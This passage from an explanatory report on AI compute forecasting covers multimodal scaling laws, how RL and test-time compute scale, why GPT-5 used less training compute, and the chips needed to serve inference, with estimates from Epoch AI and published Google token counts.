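As compute grew, late fusion improved at the same rate as early fusion. The paper's table gives a late-fusion exponent of 0.636 for model size, but this is probably a misprint, because in the text the ratio of parameters to tokens grows as C^0.076, which implies an exponent of about 0.54. The early-fusion exponent is 0.526. When the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, the model-size exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from this variation. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, trained faster and needed less memory. The choice between the two barely changes the compute needed to reach a given loss.

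Shukor and colleagues trained 76 models on each of four data mixtures and found that the model-size exponent varied with the mixture, from 0.518 to 0.582. It was lowest in the mixtures with the most captioned images, where image tokens make up more of the data. In those mixtures, extra training tokens helped more than extra parameters.

They also tested sparse models, in which each token used one of eight groups of parameters, called experts. These had a lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. As training compute C increased, the best number of active parameters grew only as C^0.361, while the best number of training tokens grew as C^0.656. At these rates, ten times the compute calls for 2.3 times the active parameters and 4.5 times the tokens.

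All of these models started from scratch, but many developers start with a language model they have already trained. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with limited data. A model that started from scratch needed over ten times as much captioned-image data to reach the same loss as one that started from a language model. (The paper uses "native" more loosely, for any model whose vision and language parts are trained together, even if the language part had been trained before.)

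That comparison leaves out the text that the language model had already trained on and the compute this took. Shukor and colleagues found a smaller penalty when their mixture included plain text. They compared their native model with one that had first trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. The native model caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to 1 trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents. A developer who already has a good language model can save compute by reusing it, but one who is planning a new model needs compute for the text training either way.

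Tian and colleagues also found that the best size for the vision encoder rises with the size of the language model. They tested encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters with language models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion. Developers often use one encoder for language models of every size, so a forecast based on current practice could underestimate the compute that larger multimodal models will need.

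### Separate laws for text and images

If text improves most with a larger model and images improve most with more data, the split of compute between model size and data that gives the lowest average loss may suit neither. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two losses in the same models, a language loss on plain text and a multimodal loss on the text that accompanies images. The models never had to predict the images themselves.

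Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained sparse models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained every model on 250 billion text tokens, plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. To find the best model size, they used two methods from the Chinchilla paper, one based on fixed compute budgets and the other on training curves. The two methods gave similar results, but this is weak confirmation because both relied on the same training runs.

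Tong and colleagues also fitted separate laws, using fixed budgets. Their models produce images as well as text, so their second loss measures how well a model generates pictures. The exponents from the three studies differ widely:

| Study and type of model | What the loss covers | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Tokens at ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | average of three kinds of data | 0.526 | 0.473 | 3.0 times |
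| Shukor and colleagues, sparse | average of three kinds of data | 0.361 | 0.656 | 4.5 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | generated images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 times |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse | text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 3.9 times |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse | generated images | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.4 times |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse | text | about 0.65 | about 0.35 | 2.2 times |
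| Wu and colleagues, sparse | text that accompanies images | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 2.1 to 2.4 times |

For sparse models, Wu and colleagues recommend using most new compute to train a larger model, while Shukor and colleagues recommend using most of it to train on more tokens. Tong and colleagues' results agree with Shukor's. Wu's models use 8 of 128 experts for each token, whereas Shukor's use 1 of 8.

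Wu and colleagues may also have overestimated their exponent, because they left the embedding out of their parameter counts and used a long warm-up of 2,000 steps, or about 17 billion tokens. Both choices had inflated Kaplan's exponent. The true exponent for Wu's models is therefore probably below 0.65, though it is hard to tell by how much.

Tong and colleagues conclude that vision needs far more data than language. In dense models, the best amount of image data grows faster with model size than the best amount of text, so going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters multiplies the best ratio of image data to text by about 51. The exponents for sparse models imply a factor of only about 10 for the same increase in active parameters. Tong and colleagues' conclusion applies to generating images. Wu and colleagues measured a multimodal loss that is closer to understanding images, and found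 only a modest shift towards tokens as they added more multimodal data.

### Whether other data can replace missing text

Images and video could postpone a shortage of text if training on them lowered the loss on text. Tong and colleagues tested this by training one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video. Adding video slightly improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on web text similar to the training data, but slightly worsened it on a separate collection of notes.

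This was a weak test, because the models had only 1.5 billion active parameters and had already trained on about 350 text tokens per parameter. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, even doubling the text would have lowered perplexity by only about 2%. An experiment on models trained on too little text would be much more informative.

Wu and colleagues provide a better measurement. With 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, their models needed about 10% less compute on text to reach the same language loss. Under their scaling exponents, that saving comes from using a smaller model and about 4% fewer text tokens, so roughly eight multimodal tokens replaced one text token. Some of the multimodal tokens were text from captions and documents, which may explain part of the saving. Saving 4% of text tokens is tiny compared with the tenfold uncertainty about the stock of public text.

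The supply of images and video is large, but its size in tokens depends on how many tokens represent each image and how many video frames are counted per second. The three captioned-image datasets that Shukor and colleagues used contain 3 billion images, or about 770 billion tokens at 256 per image. Aghajanyan and colleagues got 614 billion tokens from only 600 million images because they used four times as many tokens per image. The total stock is at least as large as these datasets. At 256 tokens per image or frame, matching the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text would take about 1.2 trillion images, or 330 million hours of video at one frame per second. At 24 frames per second, it would take 14 million hours.

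Tong and colleagues describe vast quantities of unlabelled video as largely untapped. Raw footage will probably not run out before text does, but a model may learn little from much of it. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, which a speech tokeniser turns into 180,000 tokens. The extra tokens carry tone, accent and background noise, which matter for a voice assistant but do little to help a model learn history or mathematics.

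Uncaptioned images may also be less useful for training than captioned ones. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small classifiers on two kinds of data, keeping the total amount of each fixed while changing how many examples came as matched pairs. In one task, the model received a picture of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits. For part of the answer, it had to add the fourth digit in the picture to the fourth in the recording and give the last digit of the sum. Neither the picture nor the recording alone gave any information about that part.

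Unpaired pictures and recordings helped the models learn the parts of the answer that one source could give, but never the sum. The models began to learn the sum only with at least about 2,900 different pairs, and they needed more when each pair was repeated fewer times. Extra unpaired data did not help on a test that asks whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. Extra unpaired questions helped a lot on ordinary questions about images, where the question alone often suggests the answer, and they helped more when the model also had more pairs.

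The largest of these models had 210 million parameters, and they learned from labelled answers, so their training was very different from pre-training on the web. Their result still fits what Tong and colleagues found at a larger scale. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video did better on such questions than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions. The unpaired video helped, but the model also had plenty of paired data. A forecaster who counts every hour of footage as a fixed number of text tokens will overestimate how far video can replace text.

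### Effects on text ability

Some researchers hope that training a model on images as well as text will help it reason better about the world in text. Wu and colleagues tested their models on 16 text benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% after training on text alone and 46.0% after training on the same text plus 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal version also took 30% more compute to train.

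A difference of 1.2 points could easily be noise. The score was 45.5% with 25 billion multimodal tokens and 45.2% with 50 billion, so it did not rise steadily. With the most multimodal tokens, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 48.8% to 52.4%, while the score on hard reasoning tasks fell from 45.0% to 40.8%. Wu and colleagues claim only that overall text performance stayed broadly comparable.

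On text-only questions that test spatial reasoning about mazes and maps, models trained on images consistently beat those that were not, and the gap widened as the models grew. This is good evidence that some visual knowledge carries over to text, though only for a narrow set of skills.

Training on images can also slightly worsen a model's performance on text. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, adding captioned images raised text perplexity more than any other addition, while adding video without text did not raise it. They suspected that the captions were responsible, because captions are written differently from ordinary web text. When they compared three sources of captions, those that differed most from the text corpus raised perplexity the most. Developers can limit this effect by choosing captions carefully, so it may not appear in a well-designed large run.

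The benefit of text for image generation is clearer. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the images that Tong and colleagues' models generated. Developers who want good image models therefore have a reason to train them on plenty of text.

### Effects on the compute developers buy

For a developer with a fixed budget, image tokens take compute away from text tokens. Wu and colleagues calculated how much more compute a multimodal model needs to match the language loss of a text-only model:

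| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute to match the text-only model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 9.8% |
| 30 | 16.9% |

The extra compute is less than the 10%, 20% or 30% that a developer would spend by adding the multimodal tokens while keeping the same model and text. The lower figures assume that the developer chooses the best model size for each budget, and they come from a fit that assumes the same percentage penalty at every scale.

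An increase of 5% to 17% is small next to the other uncertainties in a forecast of training compute. Developers could spend more to cover it, or avoid it by accepting slightly worse text performance. Generating images might require much more compute. Tong and colleagues argue that giving a dense model with 1 trillion parameters enough visual data would take more data and compute than developers now use for language pre-training. Developers could just as well respond by building separate, smaller image models.

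There is much less evidence about what developers choose. In one example, Denain and Wu's estimates imply that a single video model took up about a tenth of MiniMax's R&D compute budget. The company was willing to spend heavily on video, but it might have spent the same money on text if it hadn't built a video model.

Multimodal data could have a larger effect later by raising the limit that the supply of text sets on training runs. If visual tokens were as useful as text tokens, using them to double the supply from 300 trillion to 600 trillion tokens would quadruple the largest compute-optimal run, to 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is an upper estimate, since visual tokens appear to be much less useful than text for learning language. The higher limit would also matter little until runs come much closer to the text limit.

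### The distance to frontier scale

All of this evidence comes from small models. The largest run by Wu and colleagues used 3 billion active parameters and 325 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Aghajanyan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Shukor and colleagues' largest sparse run used at most about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, assuming their largest model trained on their largest dataset. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, between 40,000 and 85,000 times as much as these runs. Tong and colleagues trained some models on about a trillion tokens, but their scaling laws stop at about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of Grok 4's estimated compute.

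Shukor and colleagues tested their law on an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted its loss with an average error of about 0.6%. But that model was only twice as large as the biggest one used to fit the law, and they leave open whether the law holds for extremely large models. The text scaling laws that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared disagreed widely when extrapolated by a factor of only 300.

The disagreement over sparse models grows large when the laws are extrapolated this far. If Wu's and Shukor's laws gave the same best model size at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, they would differ by a factor of about 27 at the scale of Grok 4. An error of that size could be expensive, because no amount of data can make up for a model that is far too small.

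The effect of images on text could also change with scale. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' law, competition shrinks as models grow, so the penalty for a frontier model might be smaller than 5% to 17%, or zero. But Tong and colleagues' dense exponents imply that, for image generation, the conflict with text over the best use of compute worsens as models grow. For now, a forecaster can include image, audio and video tokens in C = 6ND with reasonable confidence, but the multimodal exponents are too uncertain to replace those for text in a forecast of frontier training runs.

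## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it has learned to imitate its data rather than to solve problems. Developers therefore train it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

Until 2024 this later training used too little compute to matter much in a forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Then OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to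 its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Reinforcement learning adds to training compute. It also teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning, which raises the compute needed to answer every question users ask.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with known answers. In each training step of their standard setup, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts. An attempt could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. A checking program compared each final answer with the correct one and scored the attempt +1 or −1.

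The software subtracts the average score for a problem from the score of each attempt to determine which attempts to reinforce. If right attempts score 1 and wrong ones −1, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones get +1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The software then rescales these numbers and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though generating the attempts used computing power.

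A reinforcement learning (RL) step can produce 11 million tokens but only 768 scores, whereas in pre-training the model learns something from every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that a model gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP in RL as in pre-training.

Most of the chips generate attempts. Khatri and colleagues used 80 GPUs for a typical run, with 64 generating attempts and 16 updating the parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes about 6. If both groups of chips stayed busy and the model learned from every token, each generating chip did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as each updating chip. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, so the generating chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

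Forecasters have to allow for low utilisation when they convert RL compute into chips. Epoch AI assumes only 5% to 20% utilisation for RL. At the midpoint of that range, the same amount of arithmetic takes twice as much chip time in RL as in pre-training.

Grading took little compute in this experiment because a simple program can check a number. For problems without a checkable answer, developers may need another model to grade the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts that model's compute as part of the RL budget, along with the number and length of the attempts, the number of updates and the size of the trained model.

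### A curve with a ceiling

To predict the results of longer runs, Khatri and colleagues fitted this equation:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling that R approaches as RL compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped, so R rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

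They tested the equation on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Using only data from the first 50,000 hours, they predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74. The two formulas are almost identical near the ceiling, but a power law can't describe the slow start, so fitting one requires leaving out early data, and an RL run has too few measurements to leave out many.

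A model can approach the ceiling with relatively little additional compute. In one set of runs, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend had a B of about 2. At that value, a model achieves 90% of its total possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. In pre-training, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

However, this ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues used the extra compute to train repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, so they did not measure what fresh problems would add. They also found several ways to raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, with little apparent increase in compute. Allowing attempts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised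 it, as did using a larger model. A sparse model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using one-sixth as much RL compute. Longer attempts and larger models require more compute per step, so developers who keep raising the ceiling this way will need more chips.

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which is a lot for published research but little for a frontier developer. Its longest run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100-hours, roughly 1/440 of the chip time for the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the first section's example. The main test also extrapolated by only a factor of two.

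Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated up to a hundredfold, but for small networks that play two video games. Average game scores were hard to predict, so the researchers ranked the trained networks with Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing their scores on the same game levels. Ratings rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a network would beat one with a tenth of its compute on about 80% of levels. Elo ratings have no maximum, unlike pass rates, so the choice of measure partly determines whether a curve appears to level off.

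Even in these games, the best model size did not always rise with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws for every RL task. Forecasters have no equation like Chinchilla's for calculating how much compute RL needs to reach a chosen level of ability.

### More computation per answer

Developers can also improve answers without further training by letting the model do more computation on each question, which researchers call test-time compute. The model can reason for longer, revise its answer, or make several separate attempts, with a majority vote or a second model used to choose among them.

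*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 500 competition maths problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. By choosing the mixture according to difficulty, the researchers matched the accuracy of 256 separate attempts with only 64. But they measured difficulty by generating 2,048 answers to each problem and did not count that compute, so a real service would save less than the fourfold reduction suggests.

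They also asked whether a developer should train a model 14 times larger or give the small one more test-time compute. If both models train on D_pre tokens, and the larger one would process D_inf tokens for users, the total compute is equal when the small model uses k times as many tokens:

k = M + 3(M − 1) × D_pre/D_inf

Here M, the ratio of the model sizes, is 14. If users need 0.16 tokens for each training token, the small model can use about 258 times as many tokens per question, but if they need 22, it can use about 16 times as many. Test-time compute therefore replaces training most efficiently in models that few people use. On the hardest problems, test-time compute helped very little, and training a larger model was a better use of compute.

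*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 maths problems, after the researchers chose the test-time method carefully. The large model uses about 405 times as much arithmetic per token, so the small one can generate hundreds of tokens for every one from the large model and still do less arithmetic. The best method depended on the model, the grader and the difficulty of the problem. The problems were also all in maths, where good graders are relatively easy to build.

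Developers may choose a method that uses more compute if it gives users faster answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer reasoning needed fewer tokens than separate attempts to reach the same accuracy. But separate attempts can run at the same time, and they reached that accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

More reasoning eventually stops helping and can do harm. Snell and colleagues had already found that their model turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones when it revised them without a safeguard. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links longer reasoning in newer models to the same problem, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports further evidence of it on questions that include images. *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026) tested versions of Google's Gemini on video. Accuracy improved a lot between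 an average of 105 and 366 reasoning tokens but only slightly between 366 and 718, and a version that used 1,021 did slightly worse. Differences between the versions may explain some of this pattern. Developers can save compute by stopping the reasoning early on easy questions, so a model's maximum reasoning length is a poor guide to its average.

### Ten times the reasoning

Suppose a model uses 100 billion active parameters, and so about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, on each token. It gets a question of 1,000 tokens, reasons for 1,000 tokens and writes an answer of 500. The table compares this with ten times as much reasoning, either in one long chain or in ten separate attempts:

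| | Short reasoning | One chain ten times as long | Ten separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000, processed once |
| Reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answer tokens | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total tokens | 2,500 | 11,500 | 16,000 |
| Compute | 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Relative to short reasoning | 1 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

The compute rises less than tenfold because the question does not get longer. If the model had started with 5,000 reasoning tokens, increasing them tenfold would have multiplied the compute by 7.9. The true increase for the long chain is somewhat larger, because relating each token to the others takes more arithmetic as the context grows. For separate attempts, using a model to pick the best answer adds more compute.

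At 10% utilisation, an H100 takes about 5 seconds to produce the short answer and about 23 seconds to produce the long one. At $2 an hour for the H100, the cost rises from 0.3 cents to 1.3 cents. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much arithmetic as 200 billion of the short answers or 43 billion of the long ones.

### How long the cost burden lasts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks these costs will become the main obstacle to further progress from reasoning models. He compared two charts of o1's scores in a maths competition, which OpenAI published with the model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows roughly the same rate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a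 10,000-fold increase.

Ord argues that RL delivered gains for little extra compute only because it started so small. If RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total 5.5 times. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL compute already equalled its pre-training compute. Ord concludes that developers will have to rely on longer reasoning, which uses extra compute every time a model answers.

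Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that RL gains come largely through longer outputs but disputes how long the added cost lasts. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at a yearly rate.

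That is good evidence that today's expensive abilities will become cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found rapid falls in the price of a given benchmark score, but it notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more costly models. Developers can still spend more on new abilities while old ones get cheaper. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the true cost may be falling more slowly.

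Epoch AI's objection to the figure of 10,000 seems stronger. OpenAI removed the compute numbers from the o1 charts, so Ord had to estimate both slopes from a few points. Better RL methods can also steepen the curve. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method, though at much lower compute. If the slope of OpenAI's RL curve doubled, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. A steeper curve would still level off unless developers found new problems or used larger models.

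Even on Ord's own figures, scaling up RL can still be worthwhile for a popular model. He estimates that ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as three times the reasoning tokens. Suppose that RL takes 2.5% of a developer's yearly compute and inference takes 50%, which is plausible for OpenAI in 2025 if final training runs took a twentieth of its compute and RL made up half of that. Multiplying RL by ten would then add 22.5% to the developer's total compute, while tripling inference would add 100%. Another tenfold increase in RL would add 225%, so longer reasoning would then take less compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, Ord similarly estimated in February 2026 that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that.

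Some of the rise in cost also comes from using models for larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task, and argues that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable growth in inference. A model that uses ten times as many tokens on a task ten times as large is no less economical than before. The developer needs more chips in either case, but customers are more likely to keep paying if the extra tokens are used to complete larger tasks.

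### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI considers its conclusion very likely.

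Reasoning methods have made it much cheaper to improve a model after pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that they could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about ten. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. The estimate is based on limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

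Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI passed up a larger training run for GPT-5 because it lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps enough problems to train on to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. Time was short because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting GPT-5 for well over a year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI got several generations of improvement without a larger pre-training run.

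OpenAI's demand for chips still grew. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. It also cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise to about $9 billion that year, nearly double the 2024 figure. A forecast based on the size of OpenAI's final training runs would have wrongly predicted a fall in demand.

The smaller run does not establish a new trend. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or problems for RL training. Grok 4's training run remains the largest known, but so much about leading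 models is secret that this is little evidence for or against the prediction.

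## The compute needed to serve users

Training compute depends on what a developer chooses to build. Inference compute depends on how much people use the result:

compute per day = users × requests per user per day × tokens per request × 2N

N is the number of active parameters, and 2N is the FLOP the model needs per token. The tokens in a request include the question, any reasoning and the answer, so longer reasoning raises demand even if no new users arrive. To turn compute into chips, a forecaster divides by what one chip really does in a day of 86,400 seconds:

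chips = compute per day ÷ (86,400 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

### Attention, memory and peak hours

The factor 2N leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to the others in its context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the missing term:

attention FLOP per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

Heads are the units in each layer that perform attention in parallel, and d_k is the length of the lists of numbers they compare, while d_v is the length of the lists they combine. The compute per token grows with the length of the context, so the total for a request grows with the square of the request's length.

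Epoch AI used this to estimate how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce. It assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. By the simple formula, a rack of 72 GB200s takes 0.7 milliseconds to read a request of 8,000 tokens. Including the computation for attention raises that to about 1 millisecond.

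Memory is a bigger problem when the model writes its answer. A model reads all the tokens of a request at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. But it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the parameters and the cache from memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to fetch them, which adds up to 0.87 seconds over an answer of 1,000 tokens.

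One fetch of the parameters serves every user whose answer the rack is generating. If 100 users each have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the arithmetic for all of them takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes about 920, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and adding users beyond that point only slows everyone down.

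Providers can use the chips' idle arithmetic capacity by processing new requests while generating answers to earlier ones. They can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check the predictions in a single pass, which Epoch AI estimates raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. Real systems reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. Its final estimates for all the chips together make it possible to work out what utilisation a forecaster should enter in the simple formula:

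| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Utilisation implied by 2N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 27% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 24% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 10% |

A forecaster who assumes 27% for every kind of request will underestimate the chips needed for the longest requests by a factor of nearly three. Caching, however, reduces the number needed. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but in a long conversation the model has already processed most of the input, and a provider that kept the cache does not have to process it again.

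The formula also holds only if requests arrive evenly over the day. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the developer needs twice as many chips as the daily total implies, although it can use the spare ones for research at night. It can also try to reduce the peak, as Anthropic has done by cutting users' quotas at busy hours and encouraging them to work at other times.

### What the published token counts measure

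Google publishes the most figures on use, in two series. The larger one covers all its products and was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Epoch AI thinks this total very likely includes both input and output, with much of it coming from the summaries in Google Search. The other series covers only direct use by customers of Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

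| Reported | All Google products, per month | Direct API use, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion |
| Early 2026 | | over 10 billion |
| April 2026 | | over 16 billion |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion | about 19 billion |
| July 2026 | | about 22 billion |
| October 2026 | | nearly 32 billion |

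The monthly totals for July and October 2025 come from a summary by the software company VectorShift. The API figures for the two Octobers come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The July 2026 figure comes from Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). API customers used 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or about 830 trillion a month, which was about a quarter of the total for all products.

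Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a figure of about 100 billion tokens a day for OpenAI in early 2024, but this counts only tokens its models generated, not those users sent. Microsoft reports its number of large customers, and the investor Tunguz cites its figure of over 250 on course to process more than 1 trillion tokens each in a year. Google counted over 375 such customers in the year to May 2026. Epoch AI cites a worldwide estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's traffic.

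Google's total shows how the formula works in practice, because it already combines users, requests and tokens per request. Over a month, 3.2 quadrillion tokens is about 1.2 billion a second. Google does not disclose the size of its models, so the table below assumes two sizes and two levels of utilisation, measured against the H100's 8-bit peak:

| Active parameters | H100s at 25% utilisation | H100s at 10% utilisation |
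|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 100 billion | 490,000 | 1.2 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Serving every token would therefore take between 3% and 25% of them, before allowing for peak hours. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, since Google has good reason to use a small model for search summaries. Even so, serving a month of this traffic takes 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, comparable to the largest known training run.

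Growth in token use has slowed. Google's total rose 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and about sevenfold in the year after. Its direct API use rose 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Google's later figures still show demand growing faster than capacity, but by a much smaller margin.

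### Agents

Software agents use far more tokens than people who chat with a model. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and each step is a new request that contains everything that has happened so far. If each step adds s tokens, then n steps send the model a total of:

s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each ends with a context of 100,000 tokens, but its requests total 2.55 million tokens because each one resends the earlier context. Most of those tokens are repeats that a cache can supply with little computation. Counting them overstates the arithmetic, though the chips still have to fetch the cache from memory for each new token.

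The average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input, and a long coding session can reach several hundred thousand.

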